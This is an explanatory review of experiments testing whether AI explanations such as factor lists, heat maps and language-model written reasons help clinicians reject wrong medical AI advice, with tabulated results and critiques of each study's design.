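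The advice still changed the estimates, typically by only 4 percentage points, but this could matter for a borderline patient. In Laxar and colleagues' analysis, a doctor who put a patient's chance of survival at about 51% had a 50% chance of choosing intensive care over palliative care. If the estimate were 4 points higher, the chance of choosing intensive care would be about 64%.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports the second experiment, in which 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important factors.

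Seeing the AI's doses shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with getting no advice. When doctors also saw the list of main factors, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor prescriptions shifted by the same amount with or without the list. Doctors took about as long over each patient with the list (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds).

How useful doctors said the lists were did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Several said the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designers, because a model may be useful precisely when it picks up patterns doctors don't normally see, and a list of unfamiliar factors is unlikely to persuade them.

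This experiment could not measure whether the prescriptions improved, because there is no agreed best dose for such patients. A single yes-or-no measure of acceptance would also miss cases where a doctor accepts the recommended dose of one drug but rejects that of the other. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman and others, 2023) studied how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations from an AI for sepsis. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sivaraman and others found that SHAP explanations usually increased clinicians' confidence in the system's predictions.

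These results may differ from the blood study's because its explanations were more convincing. The blood study's fullest version put the result in clinical terms, while some doctors in the other two experiments found the factors odd. The experiments also had different tasks and time limits, which could also explain the difference. If the explanations did matter, a display's influence depends partly on whether its factors sound sensible.

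### What happens when the advice is wrong?

To find out whether a factor list helps clinicians catch errors, researchers have to vary both the list and the correctness of the advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, did this with 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. The clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and the researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, making two-thirds of them right and one-third wrong.

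Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). Without AI, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. The table shows their scores with each kind of explanation.

| | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
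| Four factors from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Relevant prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

The score was lowest when clinicians received wrong advice with a factor list, and significantly lower than without AI. Most of this drop came from the wrong advice itself, which lowered the score from 0.357 to 0.298 when given without an explanation. Adding the list lowered it by a further 0.036, but the 95% intervals overlap widely (0.250 to 0.345 without the list and 0.214 to 0.310 with it). The experiment therefore does not establish that a factor list makes wrong advice more harmful, and it gives no sign that the list helped clinicians reject wrong advice. The list made almost no difference when the advice was right.

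The clinicians did not seem to notice when their choices got worse. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 both when they received wrong advice with a factor list and when they had no AI.

The prescribing rules may have been more useful because they included reasons against a drug as well as for it. For one patient, the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which is less suitable for someone with that patient's heart disease. A rule about heart disease would give the clinician something to check, whereas a list of factors favouring the drug might not mention the heart. When the advice was wrong, scores were highest with the rules, but the differences between the explanations could have been due to chance.

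The recommendations as a whole did not help either. The clinicians averaged 0.356 with them, almost the same as without, although they would have scored 0.667 by always following the AI. Many clinicians evidently ignored good advice. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it.

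Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, which made it hard for clinicians to learn from earlier patients when to follow the AI. The experiment also reused five patient descriptions with changed names and ages, and some clinicians may have recognised them.

### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Wrong advice is easier to reject when the error is extreme. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, then saw the AI's recommended doses and could change the prescription. For two of the patients, the AI recommended a dangerously high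 or low dose.

The researchers also asked whether the physicians would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they either stopped the dose or asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

Every physician saw four explanations next to the recommendation: the most important factors, the predicted change in the risk of death, a comparison with other possible doses, and similar cases from the training data. No group worked without explanations, so the high rejection rate does not show that the explanations helped. The physicians had already chosen their own doses and could see that the AI's were very different without the explanations. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that such extreme errors may have made the physicians look better at stopping bad advice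 than they would be with ordinary mistakes.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the physicians looked. These physicians fixed their eyes on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. They fixed their eyes on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance. They also did not look more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice.

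Nagendran and colleagues say the study was too small to rule out a real increase in attention to the explanations. The physicians' ratings of the explanations again predicted their behaviour poorly. They rated the explanations as useful overall (3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4), but their rating of a particular explanation did not correlate with how much they looked at it.

A larger problem for interpreting the result is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who read them carefully would have found no new clue that the dose had changed. The study can show whether physicians turn to explanations when something looks wrong, but not whether a good explanation would have revealed the error.

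The same is true, to a lesser extent, of the antidepressant experiment. The mistake there was a poor choice of drug, which a list of correct facts from the patient's history does not reveal. Neither experiment tested errors like those in the opening examples, where the list shows a mistyped value or makes a missing fact obvious. The Danish psychologists noticed a patient's answer about phobias because the display listed it, so a list can draw attention to something useful, but that was one case in a small study with no comparison group.

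The evidence better supports the worry that factor lists encourage misplaced trust than the hope that they help clinicians catch errors. The lists can increase trust even when their contents are random, and explanations built on them can increase acceptance. None of these experiments found that a list made clinicians better at rejecting wrong advice. A fairer test would include errors that a list could plausibly reveal and compare clinicians who see the list with others who see only the score.

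### A chart or a set of rules?

A different format might encourage clinicians to think harder about the result. Bergomi and colleagues compared a SHAP chart with AraucanaXAI, which builds a small decision tree that approximates the model for patients similar to the one being assessed. A clinician can read the tree as a series of if-then rules. The comparison also included a Bayesian network, a readable model of how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another.

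Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real patients with COVID-19. For each patient, they saw a prediction of whether the patient needed hospital care or could go home, and all three explanations. They rated how easy each explanation was to understand and how much it helped them decide, then said whether they agreed with the prediction.

SHAP was the most popular overall. Infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their cases. Emergency physicians were more divided, choosing SHAP in 44% of cases and AraucanaXAI in 36%. One emergency physician liked AraucanaXAI's tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts doctors use in emergencies. However, for two of the study's 50 patients, the tree gave a different answer from the model it was meant to explain.

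Another study of SHAP, *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026), assessed whether 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians could understand the scores and how useful they found them. Clinicians need to understand a display to use it well, but the Pavia study suggests that understanding is not enough.

Each clinician in Pavia saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones, and knew that some would be wrong. They still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions they reviewed between them. Only 50 were correct, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%).

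That figure may make the clinicians look more careless than they were. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, and some of those decisions were probably close calls. The clinicians also did not record their own decisions before seeing the prediction, so nobody knows how often they would have reached the same answer without AI. Since they saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, the study cannot show which explanations, if any, contributed to the high agreement.

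Bergomi and colleagues suggest that AraucanaXAI might reduce over-reliance because it takes more effort to read. The two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked each spent an average of more than 30 seconds on its tree, compared with 17 seconds on the SHAP chart. Yet each agreed with nine of the ten predictions, including at least four of the five wrong ones.

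## Do heat maps on medical images help clinicians catch errors?

A heat map lets a clinician check whether the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI's result are relevant. Suppose software reports probable pneumonia on a chest X-ray. If the map is brightest over a pacemaker, the clinician has good reason to distrust the result. If it is brightest over a grey patch in the lung, the software used a sensible part of the image, but the patch could be fluid or collapsed lung rather than an infection. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that such maps show where a model focused but not what it focused on. The maps can therefore expose only some kinds of error, and a fair test of them has to include those kinds.

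### A deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large experiment, led by Sarah Jabbour, that included heat maps. The experiment came before her study of hidden predictions and used the same task. Its 457 participants, who were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure.

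Each participant assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. The AI rated how likely each disease was. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only these ratings and 226 to see a heat map on the chest X-ray as well.

A standard model produced the ratings for three of the six patients, and a model that the researchers had trained to be biased produced the ratings for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age but not a sign of pneumonia. A clinician could in principle see from the map that something was wrong.

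Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, accuracy meant correct diagnoses divided by total assessments. The table shows accuracy with AI, calculated from the published changes.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The estimated benefit of the heat maps was 2.3 points (the difference is due to rounding), with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference or even done slight harm. At the most favourable end of the interval, they would have prevented less than two-thirds of the loss in accuracy.

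With the standard model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heat maps (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2) and by 4.4 points with them (2.0 to 6.9). The intervals overlap so much that the extra 1.5 points may be due to chance.

If these estimates are right, an AI with heat maps would raise average accuracy as long as fewer than about a third of its results were as bad as the biased model's. But the average could hide serious harm to one group. If a model overestimates pneumonia in people over 80, for example, a hospital's overall accuracy could improve while its oldest patients got worse diagnoses.

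### Why clinicians may have missed the problem

Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. In the bone density example, that takes several steps:

1. The clinician has to notice that the map highlights bone. This can be difficult on a chest X-ray taken from the front, because the ribs cross the lungs and many heat maps are blurred.
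2. She has to know that bones become less dense with age and that a network can use this to estimate how old a patient is.
3. She has to realise that the patient's age has raised the pneumonia rating too much. This is not obvious, because older people really are more likely to get pneumonia.
4. She has to decide how far to lower the rating, and the map gives her no number for this.

The published results do not show which step the participants failed at. A clinician who completed all four steps would still have to make the diagnosis. If everyone had recognised and ignored the biased ratings, accuracy would presumably have returned to about 73%, the level without AI.

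Radiologists described a similar limit in interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and find local errors. But it did not help them evaluate the software's reasoning in choosing the cancer's stage, which can be wrong even when every lesion is marked correctly.

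### Boxes or example images

In a 2024 experiment published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues varied the type of explanation and whether the advice was right. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two.

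Some participants saw boxes drawn around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it. Three expert radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation by hand, so the boxes were probably more precise than the heat maps that software produces.

| Physicians' accuracy | With boxes | With example images |
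|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, but the researchers warn that the study may have been too small to detect a real difference. Physicians who got wrong advice made the wrong diagnosis in about three of every four cases with either display.

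Averaged over all eight X-rays, accuracy was about 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with example images. Physicians who accepted all the advice without looking at an X-ray would have scored 75%. The study had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either display was better than none.

The boxes also shortened the time physicians spent considering the advice. The researchers measured "simple trust", their term for reliance without verification, by combining this time with whether the final diagnosis matched the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the boxes made no clear difference to how useful physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A hospital that chose between these displays with a questionnaire would probably have missed their effect on behaviour. Paul Yi, one of the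 senior researchers, said developers should consider how the form of an explanation affects reliance on the advice, according to RSNA.

Every piece of advice also came with a certainty figure between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, radiologists benefited from boxes only if the figure was low, while the other physicians benefited only if it was high. This difference is hard to interpret because the boxes were also more precise when the figure was high. The researchers chose the figures at random, so they could not help anyone identify the wrong advice, though calibrated figures might have helped.

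### Arrows that were always right

Marking an image can also help a clinician find an abnormality she would otherwise have missed, which is different from catching the AI's errors. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) studied this benefit in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Internal and emergency medicine physicians often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends, when no radiologist is available.

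Each participant received a written diagnosis for eight patients. For four of them, the X-ray also had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. A radiologist wrote the diagnoses and placed the arrows, although some participants were told that both came from an AI. The analysis covered six patients, because one had a normal X-ray with nothing to mark and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

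Accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher with arrows among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and 3.4 points higher among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The study's title emphasises the benefit to non-specialists, but the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance. The radiologists were already so accurate that they had little room to improve, though the arrows seemed to help them considerably on the hardest case.

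All the advice was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the participant agreed with it, so the accuracy score measured acceptance. A physician who agreed with every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows would have raised the score whether they helped people see the disease or made the advice more persuasive.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately gave participants correct advice, to test an ideal situation. In their earlier experiment with the same cases, some of the advice was wrong, and participants often failed to reject it. The researchers expect participants in the newer study would have done the same.

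### Estimating the age of a fetus

Nicolson and colleagues tested real AI explanations instead of marks that radiologists had drawn. Nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but in the experiment the participants had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do.

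The study had three stages, at least 24 hours apart, with 65 images in each. Participants first worked alone. In the second stage, they also saw the model's estimate of the fetus's age, given as a range of about two weeks. In the third, they saw the estimate and an explanation that highlighted parts of the scan and showed similar parts of images from the training data. The idea was that a fetus is probably about 30 weeks old if its head looks like those of other fetuses at 30 weeks.

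The participants' average error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 days with the model's estimate. With the explanation added, it was 14.3 days, but this further drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have been more accurate if they had always copied its estimate.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured appropriate reliance. Because there is no clear cutoff for a correct estimate of a continuous quantity such as age, they compared the model's error with the participant's. Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old, and a sonographer first estimates 26 weeks while the model estimates 32. The model is closer, so moving towards its estimate is appropriate reliance and staying at 26 is under-reliance. If the sonographer had first estimated 31 weeks, moving towards the model's estimate would have been over-reliance.

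By this measure, participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a clear difference. The weight of advice also changed little, from 0.65 to 0.71.

The explanations did not increase trust. Average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1. Both changes could be due to chance, but they are the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Participants were also less comfortable with using such a model in their own practice after the study (3.5) than before it (4.3). Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly, perhaps because they were doing the task for the third time.

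Individual results varied widely around these averages. Six participants became more accurate with explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range for 49% of images without explanations and 98% with them. For another, the share dropped from 97% to 69%. That person said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

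Other clinicians found that the highlighted areas did not match how they judged a scan. One said the explanations sometimes compared different parts of the skull, and that artefacts made some highlighted areas impossible to assess by eye.

Participants who said the explanations had helped them were usually those whose accuracy improved (a correlation of 0.74). In the sepsis experiments, by contrast, doctors' ratings of explanations were a poor guide to their behaviour. It would be useful if clinicians could tell whether a display was helping them, but this result comes from only ten people. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not easily decide in advance which staff should see the explanations.

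All participants also completed the stages in the same order, so practice could explain part of any improvement. A better design would show some participants the explanations first, or randomly choose which images include them.

### The effect of the map alone

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review of 51 studies, found that explanations for medical images improved clinicians' decisions in 23 of 34 assessments. Six assessments had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. Trust or confidence rose in a similar share of assessments, 24 of 33.

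But the review accepted two baselines for decisions, AI without an explanation and no AI at all. If clinicians work alone and then with an AI and a heat map, any improvement could come entirely from the AI's prediction. To isolate the map's effect, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without the map, and the count of 23 does not separate these comparisons from the rest.

In one of the review's examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction therefore accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the remaining 0.8 could have been due to chance. When the heat map led neurosurgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

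The review describes at least two other studies that isolate the display, and neither found a benefit:

- Sixteen orthopaedists were no more accurate when they saw coloured maps in addition to the AI's predictions.
- Twenty-eight clinicians who assessed possible breast cancers became less accurate as the display added certainty scores and then maps of the tumour's location. They did best with the plain AI result.

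A larger mammography experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, similarly found that heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, either alone or with numerical information. The review discusses this experiment but leaves it out of its totals because people designed the explanations by hand.

The review's findings are largely separate evidence, because it does not cite the Michigan experiment, the comparison of boxes with example images, Gaube and colleagues' study or the sonographer study. But the evidence is weak, since 33 of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians and the review rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. The review cites Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment as a further warning about heat maps, but that experiment was about prescribing for sepsis, not reading scans.

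Only six studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong results. Two found an improvement, one had mixed results, one found no effect and two found harm. Neither of the designs that helped was an ordinary heat map. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis and was tested with ten clinicians. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

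The review suggests that these designs work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but the groups were small. The review's strongest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it found higher trust and satisfaction than with heat maps. Prinster and colleagues' example images led to lower accuracy than boxes when the advice was right, and did not clearly help when it was wrong. Those images illustrated only the diagnosis the AI suggested, so physicians could not use them to check whether another disease fitted better.

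## Do written reasons from a language model help more than a confidence figure?

A language model can add details that a heat map leaves out. If the map highlights the edge of a mole, for example, the text can describe the border as irregular, which a clinician can then check. But the model can produce an equally fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026) point out in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* that the wording typically sounds confident even when the model's certainty is low, and that clinicians cannot see that certainty.

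The results of two recent experiments on written reasons seem to conflict. Physicians gained less from written reasons than from any other display in one experiment, but more in the other.

### Reasons for another model's diagnosis

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. The 2025 preprint gives the detailed results, and *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

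Lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Physicians had a harder task, because they had to type up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with no patient history. Their AI was right in about 79% of cases. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction with a confidence figure
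- a Grad-CAM heat map
- three similar images with the same diagnosis as the prediction
- a few written reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that works with text and images.

An image model separate from GPT-4V made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and told it to list supporting reasons and write nothing else. These instructions did not allow it to dispute a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4V also had no access to the image model's computation, so its reasons could not describe how that model had reached its answer.

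Some participants answered on their own first, then saw the AI's result and answered again. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed. (The physicians' figures are adjusted for differences such as experience.)

| | Lay people, all images | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, first diagnosis | Physicians, any of three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
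| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Physicians' first diagnoses improved most with the prediction and confidence figure and least with written reasons. But the 8.1-point gap between the two was not close to statistical significance. Its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the confidence figure to 4.4 points in favour of written reasons, and the preprint gives two p-values for it, 0.268 and 0.205. The ranking also depends on the measure, as the heat map came first when any of the three diagnoses could count as correct.

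The experiment cannot show whether the confidence figure helped, because no group saw a prediction on its own. The preprint mentions the figure only when describing the first display and does not say whether the other displays included it. If they did, the experiment tested the effect of adding written reasons to a confidence figure; otherwise, it compared the two. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but those clinicians also saw the confidence figure.

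For lay people, written reasons resembled Display A in the hundred-case example, raising accuracy most when the AI was right and lowering it most when the AI was wrong. Neither difference from the confidence display was statistically significant alone, but the two together were (p = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that written reasons made lay people follow the AI more closely.

Average accuracy still rose most with written reasons, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with the confidence display, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, written reasons would give higher average accuracy than the confidence display as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

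The type of mistake matters more here than average accuracy, because the AI helped lay people avoid false alarms without clearly helping them recognise cancer. Across all four displays, their accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, and the melanoma gain could be due to chance.

Lay people also had trouble judging the quality of the reasons. Three dermatologists rated each explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written reasons still raised accuracy by about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps did. When the AI was wrong, GPT-4V rarely invented features but more often exaggerated real ones to fit the wrong answer, for example by describing an unusual but harmless mole as asymmetrical.

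### Could the physicians have been misled?

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any display. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the bad advice, and Columbia DBMI calls that expertise a firewall. The physicians' starting accuracy makes this conclusion hard to establish.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases. Each physician received wrong advice on two or three photographs. At that rate, the wrong advice could have overturned about three correct answers among ten physicians. Lay people started at 69.7% and saw two wrong predictions each, so it could have overturned about 14 correct answers among ten of them.

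Accuracy also stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another. For example, a physician might think a rash is psoriasis when it is really an early skin lymphoma. If the AI suggests eczema and she switches to that, she has adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis, but her score remains zero. To show whether physicians resisted wrong advice, the researchers would need to report how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

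Xu and colleagues tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who appeared to rely on the AI more than the physicians did. After adjustment, the share of "deferential" participants, who were right only when the AI was right, was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (p = 0.037).

This measure of deference partly reflects participants' knowledge. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each photograph would get both of two photographs wrong 78% of the time, and all of three wrong 69% of the time. The researchers would usually count such a person as deferential. So even if the AI had influenced nobody, deferential participants would tend to have lower accuracy before seeing the AI's output, which is what the researchers found.

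Written reasons may also have helped physicians judge when they were likely to be wrong. Without AI, physicians' confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08). With written reasons, the correlation was 0.49, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Physicians who know when they are likely to be wrong can ask a dermatologist, but this experiment did not test whether they would.

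The evidence that it matters whether the person or the AI answers first is weaker than the summaries suggest. Participants who saw the AI's result from the start later reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Their final accuracy differed from that of people who had answered alone first by only 0.5 points for lay people and 2 points for physicians, which could easily be due to chance.

The share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw written reasons first. But the experiment divided 153 physicians among eight groups, an average of about 19 per group, so the difference amounts to only a few people. The supplement reports no significant effect of order on physicians' deference. Zewe describes a proposal to have users commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The proposal may be sensible, but these results alone are weak support for it.

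### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from written reasons. In the study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A control group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4, which made the diagnosis itself.

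The plain answer gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The step-by-step answer explained how the patient's history and images led to one diagnosis.

| | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses with wrong reasons that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
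| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step answer | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step AI answers were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw plain answers (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning let radiologists check the AI's logic and correct its errors. However, when both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step answer as often as the plain one, which does not support this explanation.

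Mistakes in the reasoning also did not make radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis. They followed 94.0% of correct diagnoses when the step-by-step reasoning contained a mistake and 90.8% when it did not. If they had been using the reasoning to test the diagnosis, they should have rejected more of the answers with flawed reasoning.

The published rates allow a rough breakdown of the 7.2-point gap. The plain answer was right in 15 of the 20 cases, and radiologists followed it in about 89% of those, which gives 13.3 correct diagnoses. The step-by-step answer was right in 16, and they followed it in about 92%, which gives 14.8. The difference is about 1.45 cases in 20, or 7.2 points, which is the whole gap. Up to 0.9 of those cases came from the AI being right about one more patient, and the rest came from radiologists accepting right answers slightly more often.

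Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step may therefore have helped mainly by improving its diagnosis. A hospital could get that benefit by having the model work through the steps and display only the conclusion.

Spitzer and colleagues ran several checks, with mixed results:

- After they adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and reasons were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step answers than with plain ones (p = 0.016).
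- After adjustment for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the gap was 7.0 points and no longer significant (p = 0.081). The paper prints the same figures for another comparison, so one of the two may be a misprint.
- When they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with plain answers, 94.0% with step-by-step answers and 95.8% with lists. They found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasons in these cases.

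The third check makes the AI's advice comparable, but it removes the cases where the format changed the AI's answer. With only 23 radiologists in the step-by-step group, chance differences in skill could also have contributed to the gap.

The list of five diagnoses included written reasons and was about as long as the step-by-step answers, but it brought no clear improvement. Radiologists often followed its first diagnosis when that diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can look complete, so people stop considering diagnoses not on it. Radiologists still rated all three formats as similarly helpful.

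GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice.

### Why might the two results differ?

The two results may be compatible, since a small benefit of 1 to 4 points would fit both experiments. The upper end of Xu and colleagues' interval is a 4.4-point benefit for physicians from written reasons over a prediction with a confidence figure. The lower end of Spitzer and colleagues' interval is a 0.3-point benefit from step-by-step reasons over a plain answer.

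If the two experiments' results really differ, the source of the diagnosis is a likely cause. In the skin experiment, every display came with the same image model's predictions, so written reasons could not make those predictions more accurate. In the radiology experiment, asking for reasons changed the diagnosis. The skin experiment therefore better isolates the effect of written reasons on the reader.

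The physicians also differed in how they could check the reasons. A radiologist who read that a patient's long-standing blindness suggested an eye tumour could find the blindness in the case description and look for the tumour on the scan. The primary care physicians had only a photograph, and they diagnosed that kind of disease poorly on their own. Experts may get more from explanations in their own specialty. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), for example, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions and 82.7% with explanations added.

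Spitzer and colleagues did not show participants a confidence figure, so their experiment cannot establish whether written reasons help more than one. The plain answers also averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, so the experiment does not exactly compare reasons with a bare diagnosis either.

Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 from early 2024. A more accurate model gives wrong advice less often, so following it too readily does less harm. But if it also writes more persuasively, its remaining errors could be harder to notice. Spitzer and colleagues expect the accuracy differences between prompts to shrink with newer models, which could remove much of the advantage of step-by-step answers in their study.

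### How to get a certainty figure from a language model

An image model that chooses among fixed diagnoses produces a score for each one, but a language model produces text, so developers have to decide what its certainty refers to. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main approaches.

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask how certain it is. It might answer "heart attack, 90% certain". The model generates the 90% the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing ensures that such answers are right nine times out of ten. Villavicencio and colleagues cite evidence that having the model reason through the question first can make its stated certainty more accurate, but they note that current methods often still give high certainty to wrong answers.

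The second approach uses the probabilities with which the model chooses its words. Before each word or fragment (a token), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it splits a diagnosis into three tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The probability of the whole diagnosis is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Because longer words and answers get lower products simply from having more tokens, developers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

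uncertainty = 1 − e^(average log probability)

In this example, the result is 1 − 0.71, or 29%. Depending on the formula, the screen can therefore show 36% or 71% certainty for the same answer from the same model.

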